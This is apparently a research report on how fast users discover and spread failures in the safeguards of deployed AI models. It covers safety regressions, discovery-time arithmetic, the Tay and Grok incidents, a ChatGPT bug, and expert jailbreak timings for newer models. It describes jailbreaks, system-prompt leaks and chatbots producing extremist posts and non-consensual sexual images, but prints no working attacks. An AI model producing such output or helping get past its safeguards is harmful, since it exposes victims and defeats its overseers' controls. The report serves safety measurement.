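# How Quickly Users Find and Spread Failures in the Safeguards of Deployed AI Models

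## What is a safety regression, and how would one time its exploitation?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer large language models to the public as online services. These programs have learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks, and some of what they have learned is dangerous. The companies therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures that keep a model from giving harmful help. When a safeguard fails, a user may find the failure within hours, or nobody may find it for months, and the finder may tell the company, post it online or keep quiet. How much harm the failure can do before the company fixes it depends largely on how quickly these steps happen.

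### Safeguards, and ways past them

A public model usually has several safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. A safety classifier, a separate AI system, checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. Access limits restrict the riskier abilities to vetted customers, and monitoring lets staff look for abuse in past conversations. Anthropic lists all four in a post on the cybersecurity protections of its model Claude Fable 5. Because these safeguards overlap, users cannot always exploit a failure in one of them. If the model starts answering requests it should refuse, a classifier may still block them.

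A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for only one forbidden request, while a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of them. Developers employ or invite people to look for these faults, a practice called red-teaming, and many other people look for them uninvited. Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity includes a "discoverability" score for how easily an attacker could get the method. A jailbreak already in public circulation gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

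### What counts as a regression

Software engineers call it a regression when a change to a program breaks something that used to work. A safety regression is a change to a deployed system that makes a previously effective safeguard fail. It differs from a standing weakness, which has been there since release, and from a new technique, which is a better attack on an unchanged system.

From outside the company, a regression and a standing weakness look much alike. Suppose a company updates its model on a Monday and a jailbreak starts to circulate on the Tuesday. The update may have opened the gap, or the gap may have existed since the model's release and the timing may be a coincidence. Running the same jailbreak on the old version would show which, but by then only the company may still have access to that version. Without the answer, one can't tell whether to measure the time to exploitation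 from the update or from the model's release. Hardly anyone has timed a regression from the change that caused it. Most published timings start from the release of a new model or the appearance of a new technique.

Safeguards rarely work every time or fail every time. A model that refuses a question ninety-nine times may answer it the hundredth, so a regression is usually a rise in the failure rate. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured such rates early on in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. They assembled 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. They asked each one first on its own and then inside the jailbreak with the most user votes in a large public collection, and labelled the answers by hand.

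| Share of the 100 questions answered directly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked plainly | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, asked plainly | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4's safeguards had become much stronger, and Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer in June. GPT-3.5's responses to the jailbreak barely changed. Its safeguards weakened slightly on plain questions asked without the jailbreak, which is the only sign of a regression in the table.

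It is a weak sign, because six more answers in a hundred is a small difference and these models can answer the same question differently when run again. On a separate set of opinion questions, Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice and found that its answers differed 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this repeat run the closest published counterpart to its own check against chance. The paper also says that neither Chen and colleagues nor the later drift studies it reviews report the resolution of their measurements. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell a small regression from noise.

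### How a safeguard weakens after release

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides the changes companies make after release into changes to the model itself, to the parts around it (such as classifiers and instructions), and to the product the user sees. Any of these can weaken a safeguard without anyone intending it.

Retraining changes the model itself, and it can improve one behaviour while worsening another. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, and it began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The safety documents that accompany new versions also show smaller regressions, such as the "light regressions" OpenAI reported between the "thinking" versions of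 GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 with automated jailbreaks and broke the newer model more often, though the newer model did slightly better on child safety. Franco used a different attacking model in the later round, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

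Developers check for safety regressions before release. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on prompts resembling real traffic mainly for this purpose. A person still has to review a worse score. When GPT-5.5 appeared to do worse on hateful content, OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

Fine-tuning is additional, shorter training on a narrower set of examples. It typically adjusts numbers throughout the model, so training on one subject can alter the answers on another, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). It may also unintentionally weaken a refusal. A developer can change the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, without any training. Modified system prompts were behind three incidents in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

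When a model gains a new feature, such as the ability to read web pages or operate other software, harmful requests can arrive in forms that the old safeguards and tests did not cover. Protection can also differ between two services that offer the same model. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter. A customer who moves from Azure to OpenAI's API loses a safeguard even though the model has not changed.

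Safety regressions can also come from faults in serving, the system that runs the model and passes requests between its parts. A bug that skipped the classifier would leave refusal training as the only safeguard. Chauvin and colleagues add that some providers may quietly run a compressed version of a model to save money, or a lighter one at busy hours. Either might refuse less reliably than the model that was tested for safety. There is little public evidence of safeguards failing this way.

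A developer may also loosen a classifier on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its assessments showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. When the biology classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. Many of the flagged questions were harmless questions about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it blocks out of caution.

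Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how the company narrowed that margin. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing benign uses in detail, and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. They built new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier, then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and requests about "dual-use" research, which could serve either medicine or an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, switches to the weaker model on biology fell by about 85%. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

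That change loosened the safeguard without causing a known failure. In Anthropic's checks, the classifier still stopped dangerous help. But a narrower margin leaves less room for error, because a wide one also catches dangerous requests that a more precise boundary would misclassify as safe. The 85% figure measures how often the system switches models, not how many harmful requests get through. If the new boundary does contain a gap, outsiders know roughly when it opened, which is unusual.

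### Six events and the gaps between them

Security researchers had the same trouble dating flaws in ordinary software. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) divided the life of a software flaw into birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. Scripting is the point at which someone automates or simplifies the attack so that people with little skill can carry it out. They dated a flaw's birth from deployment and ignored internal testing. Birth, discovery and disclosure always come in that order, while correction, publicity and scripting can follow in any order. They warned that the original discovery often can't be dated, because the discoverer may never tell anyone.

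A timeline of a safeguard's failure needs only six events: the developer ships the change that weakens it, someone gets past it for the first time, someone reports the failure to the developer, a working method appears in public, large numbers of people use that method, and the developer puts a working fix in place. Not every real case includes all six or follows this order, and the developer may well learn of the problem from a public post.

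| Interval | Runs from | Runs to | Can an outsider measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery time | Change shipped | First finding | Rarely; both dates are usually private |
| Reporting lag | First finding | First report to the developer | Only if the finder or the developer publishes the dates |
| Sharing lag | First finding | Public sharing | Only if the finder says when the finding happened |
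| Uptake time | Public sharing | Mass use | In part; the developer's logs hold the full count |
| Repair time | First report to the developer | Fix | Only if the developer publishes the dates |
| Exposure window | Change shipped (for a regression) | Fix | Only if both dates are public, or if someone tests continuously |

Public sharing is the one event that an outsider can usually date. The change that introduced the regression is much harder to date. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that two flag safety-relevant changes in their public notes. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system they are using is the one in the published safety evaluation. Model names are also little help. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

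A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through the same programming interface in mid-August and early October 2025. It found roughly ten times more negative than positive behaviour in August, but by October positive behaviour led by a similar ratio. GPT-4o scored about the same in both rounds, which makes a measurement fault a less likely explanation. An outsider could date this improvement only to within two months, and a regression would have been no easier to date.

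Continuous testing can do better. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 model services every hour for more than four months. Their method sends a single letter and records the probabilities the model assigns to the first fragment of its reply. These probabilities vary between requests, so the test compares averages and estimates how often randomly reshuffling the readings would produce a difference as large as the one observed. They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. Monitoring one service this way costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities, and a detected change may not involve a safeguard.

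Outsiders can most easily see the time between a public post and an announced fix. Using the post as the date of discovery can make discovery look slower than it was, since the finder may have used the method privately for weeks. Failures that nobody posts are missing from the record, and some of them may have had the longest exposure windows.

Even a complete set of dates needs a baseline, because events can happen in a good order by chance. *On the Desirability of Possible Histories*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, counts it as bad when attacks come before the maker knows of the flaw. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* calculates how often good and bad orders would arise by chance if every permitted next event were equally likely. On that assumption, the maker knows of the flaw before any attack in 75% of cases, but a fix is in place before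 the public knows in only 3.7%. These percentages follow from the assumption and were not measured on real flaws. Still, they suggest that hearing of one jailbreak before anyone abuses it is weak evidence of a developer's skill.

### A simple model of the wait

Discovery time is the interval that outsiders can least often observe, so it helps to have a rough idea of what governs it. Suppose that N people each make r attempts a day to get past a weakened safeguard, and that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average. The group makes N × r attempts a day, so:

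mean wait in days = 1 / (N × r × p)

In an invented example, 12,000 users make 10 attempts a day each, and p is 1 in 100,000. The group can expect 1.2 successes a day, with a mean wait of 0.83 days. If 50 testers at the company make 100 attempts a day each with the same p, they can expect 0.05 successes a day, with a mean wait of 20 days. Although each tester makes ten times as many attempts as each user, the users make 24 times as many in total. To expect as many successes a day as the users, the testers would need attempts that are 24 times as likely to succeed.

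The time a group takes to find the gap can differ widely from the mean. The chance that a group has found nothing after t days is about e^(−N × r × p × t). With the same invented numbers, testers who get 20 days alone with the system before the change ships have a 63% chance of finding the gap, and would need about 60 days to reach 95%. If both groups start on the same day, the testers find it first only 4% of the time.

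The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent and that p is known. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small test can give a very misleading estimate of p. The chance of drawing out a harmful answer varies enormously between queries, and a few queries often account for much of the risk. If every attempt were a fresh random draw, the average p would still give the right mean wait, but a test of a few hundred queries will probably miss the dangerous ones and greatly underestimate that average. Jones and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the ten highest-risk queries in a test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They assumed that attackers do not adapt, but real attackers usually learn from failed attempts,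 so p rises as they continue.

Copying breaks independence more thoroughly. The jailbreak that Chen and colleagues tested was a popular prompt from a public website, and people who paste the same prompt are not searching independently. If nine in ten of the 12,000 users' attempts repeat something that has already failed, and the repeats are worthless, the wait grows from 0.83 days to 8.3. In practice repeats have a little value, because a model that refuses a prompt most of the time may answer it on another try. After the first success, copying helps users, because everyone who pastes the working prompt has a far higher chance of success than the original p. The formula is therefore not useful for estimating how quickly mass use follows.

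The number of attempts will not stay constant either. If a company announces that it has relaxed a classifier, people have a reason to test it that day, whereas after a silent change users make only the attempts they would have made anyway. Some of those attempts will succeed without anyone noticing the change, because a user who has never asked the question before can't know that the model refused it last week.

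## How fast have users exploited safeguards that failed in live products?

When a chatbot answers in public, people can see that a safeguard has failed without testing it themselves. Microsoft's chatbot Tay failed in public in 2016, and Grok has done so twice since. In all three cases, abuse was widespread within hours or days. A fourth failure, a bug in ChatGPT, affected private conversations and became known because journalists looked for it.

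Of the four failures, only Grok's in July 2025 is clearly a safety regression whose duration the company has published. Tay was faulty from launch, and Grok's image editing was a new feature. The ChatGPT bug may well have been a regression, but OpenAI gave no start date in its statement.

### Tay's first day

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was an experiment in "conversational understanding", and anyone could talk to it by public tweet or direct message (IEEE Spectrum, *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation*, 2019). Within hours, it was repeating users' racially charged remarks and then producing its own (eWeek, *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*).

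Microsoft suspended Tay's account within 16 hours of release. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. That is an average of at least 100 tweets a minute, but the total includes all of Tay's tweets, so it is only an upper limit on the number of abusive ones.

Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". Two days after the launch, its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the tweets, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). The claim of coordination is Microsoft's own, and the company had some reason to prefer it to admitting that ordinary users could do the same thing unaided. Coordinated and independent misuse are also hard to tell apart on Twitter, because when one person gets an offensive reply and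 others see it and try the same thing, it looks like a campaign to the company.

Tay is weak evidence about current models because Microsoft built it years before developers had today's refusal training and classifiers, and its users exploited a weakness it had from launch. Still, it is an early example of a company losing control of a public chatbot in less than a day.

### Grok's sixteen hours

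The July 2025 failure fits the definition of a safety regression much better. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, owns X and makes Grok, whose X account replies publicly when users mention it. On 8 July, the account praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to the AFP report in ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025).

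xAI published an explanation late on 11 July. It blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which was separate from the language model itself, and said the update had been active for 16 hours. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the post. The update had brought in what xAI called "deprecated code", meaning code that should have been out of use. The code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", extremist ones included, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports.

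The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* attributes the fault to an outdated system prompt instruction that led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X. This is compatible with the old code explanation if that code supplied the instruction. Either way, the safeguard failed because of a change to the system around the model, not to the model itself.

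The fault also explains how users could provoke Grok so easily. If a thread already contained extremist posts, calling Grok into it could be enough to get a similarly extremist answer. Some users surely did this on purpose. Others may have done so by accident, and xAI's explanation gives no way to tell them apart.

The 16 hours between the faulty update and its removal are an exposure window in the strict sense. Such figures are rare, and this one rests only on xAI's account. The time of the first bad answer is missing, so discovery can only be said to have taken less than 16 hours. According to AFP, X deleted some of the posts only several hours after they were discovered. The number of posts is also unclear.

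The faulty code behind Grok's failure was live for less than a day, but an outsider could easily have overestimated that window. A few days before the failure, Musk had promoted an update that would "significantly" improve Grok's responses. Counting from that announcement would have given a window of several days.

### Grok's image editing

The third failure lasted longer and produced far more output. On 24 December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit images with Grok, including images other people had posted, without their permission. Harrison Dupré (2026), in the news site Futurism's running timeline *Live Coverage*, reports that requests to undress women and girls took off between 28 and 31 December. She also cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day, which found that a growing number of users were already getting sexualised images from Grok on 20 to 22 December.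 Part of the weakness therefore predated the feature, which made it much easier to exploit on strangers' photographs.

On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. For their New York Times report *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted Grok's image posts using data from an analytics company. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many.

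Many people made these requests, and they needed no special method. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, covers 20,000 of the images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Some 8,500 different users had asked for them. In 53% of the images someone appeared in minimal clothing, and about four in five of those people appeared to be women. The most common words in the requests were ordinary words for clothes and for putting them on or taking them off.

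Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok for any purpose. About 95% were replies to other posts, and nearly all of those replies came from someone other than the original post's author. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts were requests for images. Neither collection was exhaustive, so the percentages may not hold for all of Grok's output.

#### How many images?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives the best-known estimate, which is that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including some 23,000 of children. The group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly on X since 29 December. It sorted the sample with AI assistance and manual review (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes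 in 11 days*, 2026). It classified about 65% of the sample as sexualised, and 101 images as sexualised images of children, then scaled those shares up to the full total.

Sampling error could change the 3 million estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 cases. If the group labelled every image correctly, the plausible range for these images is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

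The definition of "sexualised" makes a bigger difference. The group included anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That definition can include a user who asked for a picture of himself in swimming trunks. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women and aimed to be conservative. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that there were 1.8 million such images, at least 41% of the posts.

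Other counts from those weeks are even lower. The detection company Copyleaks saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the stream it was watching, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 5 and 6 January, or 112 a minute. These figures can't be used to measure growth because each count covered a different set of posts and used a different definition. They do show that the abuse was happening on a very large scale by the first week of January.

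Both large estimates cover only public posts on X. People also make images in private on Grok's own app and website, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery, found that users had made sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 with the app. The estimate of 3 million is therefore certainly too low as a count of everything Grok made, though it may be too high as a count of people undressed against their will on X.

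#### Restrictions in stages

On 8 January (9 January according to Harrison Dupré), X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell a great deal, but paying users could still use it to undress strangers in pictures. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also promised to block users from generating such images where they are illegal.

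By the following day, reporters from Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge had found that the app and website would still produce nude images of real people. A week later, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account on X was mostly ignoring requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. X imposed its first limit 15 days after the feature was announced, and its first limit aimed at the abuse itself after 21 days. The failure on the app and website had still not been fixed when Conger and colleagues wrote.

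Later reports suggest that xAI has still not closed January's gap. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. Those images may be old, so they don't prove that Grok was still making new ones. Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) gives more direct evidence, reporting that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said in September that Grok continued to generate banned content. Users may have been exploiting what was left of January's gap or something newer, so the September finding can't be timed as a separate case.

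#### The regulators

Governments reacted within days of the surge. On 2 January India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on what it had done, and French prosecutors said they would investigate. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X and xAI by 5 January. Malaysia and Indonesia imposed blocks on 11 January, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation the next day. X introduced its two restrictions while these actions were under way. Government pressure probably hastened them, though press coverage and public anger were also growing.

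Regulators have taken much longer to reach decisions. The European Union opened its own investigation on 26 January, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). IT-Online reports that it had already asked X in September 2025 about Grok's antisemitic posts that summer. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed the British case as open on 14 October. By then, Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued even provisional findings.

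The European investigation was also undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* whether Europe needed more AI rules or should enforce the ones it had. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far assessed Grok as a risk. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

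Vergnolle goes further and says that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If that is right, the episode hardly counts as a safeguard failing, because there was little for users to get around.

### The ChatGPT bug

In April 2025, TechCrunch tested ChatGPT with accounts registered to minors. It wrote erotic text for an account registered to a fictional 13-year-old. OpenAI told TechCrunch that its rules allow such material only in narrow contexts, such as scientific or historical ones. It said that "a bug allowed responses outside those guidelines" and that it was deploying a fix. The South African technology site htxt carried the statement.

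The word "bug" could mean either that a change had broken a working safeguard or that the weakness had existed since release. The statement gave neither the date the bug appeared nor the number of young people it had affected, and "actively deploying a fix" does not establish when the fix was complete. Without those dates, it is unclear how long the bug took to discover or how long users were exposed to it.

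The order of events is clearer. OpenAI was already working on a fix when it answered the journalists, so it knew of the bug before their readers did. This was close to what security researchers call coordinated disclosure, although the journalists were reporting a story and had no duty to wait for the fix. Large numbers of users do not seem to have exploited the bug afterward, and it is hard to see who would have, since adults had no use for a flaw that affected accounts registered to children.

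### What the speed depended on

| | Tay | Grok, July 2025 | Grok's image editing | ChatGPT bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | New product | Faulty update around the model | New feature | Unknown |
| Kind of failure | Standing weakness | Regression | New feature that widened an existing weakness | Possibly a regression |
| Start to widespread abuse | Hours | Under 16 hours | 4 to 7 days | Unknown |
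| Start to first effective step | Under 16 hours | 16 hours | 15 days (paying users only), 21 days (targeted limit on X) | Unknown |
| Outputs | Over 96,000 tweets, harmless ones included | Unknown | About 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, on the broadest estimate | Unknown |
| Where the outputs appeared | Mostly in public | In public | In public on X, in private elsewhere | In private |

Skill doesn't explain the differences, because none of these failures took much skill to exploit. Users got what they wanted from Tay and Grok with plain requests or by replying to a post, and TechCrunch's journalists needed only an account with the right age on it. When nearly every plain request succeeds, the p in the earlier formula is close to 1 and discovery takes only until somebody asks. These four cases don't show how much a more difficult method would have slowed people down, because none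 of the failures resisted plain requests.

Public visibility seems more important, since the three fast cases all played out on social networks. But people could time and count those cases only because they were visible. People outside OpenAI can't rule out that teenagers found the ChatGPT bug on its first day.

Grok's images allow a fairer comparison because one company, xAI, offered similar abilities publicly on X and privately on its app and website. xAI restricted the public version first, so visibility probably shortened the exposure window on X, even as it spread the abuse. Nobody outside the company can count what people made in private, so it is impossible to tell whether they abused that version more slowly.

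The main evidence that users copied one another is the jump in Grok's image output after 31 December. Users had the editing feature for most of the nine days before Musk's posts, but output in those days was about a fourteenth of what followed. As far as anyone outside xAI knows, the safeguards were as weak on 27 December as on 3 January. If so, weaker safeguards can't explain the increase, but by 3 January millions more people had seen the feature used. The totals include harmless images, and some of the increase may have come without Musk, since the trend was already growing on 28 December.

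A request on X is also unusually easy to copy. Anyone reading the thread sees the words, the original photograph and the result together, and can use the same words under another photograph without joining a jailbreak forum or keeping a prompt up to date. Each public image in the Grok cases also showed people how to make more, so it is impossible to separate the effect of easy copying from the effect of public visibility. I would not expect a failure that needed a long, carefully built prompt to spread nearly this fast, even if the results were public, but I can't confirm that from these cases.

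### The failures nobody noticed

All four failures are known because somebody noticed them and the press covered them. Collections such as the AI Incident Database also depend on people submitting reports. A regression can therefore begin and end without leaving a public record. A user who gets a forbidden answer may not report it, and the developer may find the fault in its own logs and fix it without announcing it.

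This selection effect distorts any estimate of speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies ship 100 regressions. Users would take an average of one day to find each of the 20 easy ones and 200 days to find each of the 80 difficult ones, but after 30 days an update happens to remove any regression that remains. By the same exponential formula, users find practically all of the easy 20 but only about 11 of the difficult 80. They find these 31 regressions in an average of 6 days. If all 100 had stayed open until somebody found them, the average would have been 160 days.

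Public dates can also be too late, since some people may have been abusing a failure before anyone reported it publicly. The ChatGPT bug could be an example. Late dates make exploitation look slower than it was, while the omission of slow discoveries makes it look faster, and there is no good way to tell how far the two errors cancel.

They also over-represent failures that anyone can recognise, such as praise for Hitler or a stranger's photograph altered to remove her clothes. If a regression let a model give slightly too much help with a toxin, most people who came across it would see an ordinary chemistry answer.

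## How long does it take to break a newly released model?

Unlike Tay and Grok, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI refuse most plain requests for dangerous help, so a user has to work to get past the safeguards. Three common measures of that work are the calendar time from a model's release to the first public claim that someone has broken it, the hours an expert needs to produce a universal jailbreak, and the money an attacker spends per jailbreak found. These measures can differ widely for the same model. The first public claim that someone had broken Claude Fable 5 came about a day after its release, but testers who tried 1,500 attacks on it could only estimate a minimum cost per jailbreak, because none of the attacks worked.

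Almost all of this evidence concerns standing weaknesses in new models. Only a comparison of two versions of Grok comes close to measuring a regression.

### The claim against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. At launch, flagged questions on cybersecurity or biology went to the weaker Opus 4.8. About a day later, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker well known for jailbreaks, announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described using several AI agents to do the prompting, and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

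Pliny also released what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt. The release matters little, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not treat revealing one as a security risk.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly every language model and does not turn off the classifiers. Anthropic also examined Pliny's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the others contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had got truly dangerous help past the safeguards.

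Both sides may be describing the same events accurately. Pliny apparently got answers to requests that the model would normally refuse, and many people would call that a jailbreak. Anthropic uses the word here only for methods that defeat its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Some answers may also have come from another model, since a user could easily mistake an answer from Opus 4.8 for one from Fable 5. But only Anthropic has the logs to check this, and it had a stake in the result.

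Screenshots can't establish how long a new model took to break. They leave out failed attempts, so nobody can use them to work out how often a method succeeds. An answer about explosives may alarm a layperson but contain nothing that isn't in a textbook. An expert would need the full text to judge it, and a responsible finder would not post that. Anthropic's draft severity scale assigns the lowest rating to a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, however many subjects it covers. That rule is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it is little help in measuring how long refusal training remained effective.

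Even when a claim is sound, calendar time is a poor measure of a safeguard's strength. It depends on how many people are trying and how quickly they announce success, and a famous model attracts more attempts and more publicity. Counting from launch can also leave out earlier attempts, because outside testers often have access before the public does. Some of Fable 5's testers had already got past part of its safeguards by launch day.

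### Ten minutes, then seven hours

Measuring how many hours experts need to break a model removes the effect of publicity. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests safeguards in partnership with the leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts tried to get both systems to help with misusing biology. They needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system. The later system took them more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well. Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, which the institute rounds to a 40-fold increase.

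That figure comes from two systems, which the UK AI Security Institute does not name, in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it does not show how fast the whole industry is improving. The institute also found that some very recent models fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. A different pair of systems from the same period might have shown no rise at all. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and it attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

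The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. It later found one for cybersecurity requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that this jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, so there is no record of how long the repair took.

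Even after the 40-fold rise, the attack took only six or seven hours of expert work. The rise probably most affects who can do the work. Anyone who reads the right forum can apply a public method in ten minutes, but the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop something like the second attack. The hours also leave out the years those experts spent building up their methods. Paid contests, such as the public challenge Anthropic ran in February 2025, record the time spent by a much more mixed group of people.

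### Did anyone find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5?

The institute also tested the final version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before launch, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes the interim findings. Within a few hours, the institute's testers developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work, in which the model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The model sometimes completed several malicious steps, but the testers could not reliably get it to finish a long task. They were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model.

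Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of the model. The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic defines the term strictly. Its system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and the tasks Anthropic gave testers included developing ransomware and compromising a target system. A method that gets many separate questions answered but can't be used to complete such tasks does not qualify.

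Getting a jailbroken model to finish a long task is much harder than getting it to answer a single request. Suppose a jailbreak works on 75% of individual requests, and each step of a task is an independent attempt with no retries. A ten-step task would then succeed only about 6% of the time. Real attackers can retry, so they would succeed more often, but the difficulty still grows with every step. OpenAI uses similar reasoning in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) to explain why it concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and the effort would rise steeply for an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each one.

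Some researchers use a looser definition and call a jailbreak universal if it works on three-quarters of single requests in one subject. The institute's single-question jailbreak might well qualify, but outsiders can't check because the interim findings don't include its success rate.

Anthropic also wrote that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor, meaning that they mostly unblocked requests within its safety margin. This is harder to reconcile with the institute's findings, because the institute had obtained answers about exploitation, and Anthropic's published list of cyber uses puts exploit development in a high-risk category that it intends to block. Anthropic may have meant only reports made after launch, or it may have judged those answers harmless.

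When Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, the public had also had access to the model for only about three days. The company had suspended it on 12 June, under US export controls that followed a report by Amazon researchers, and did not restore it until 1 July.

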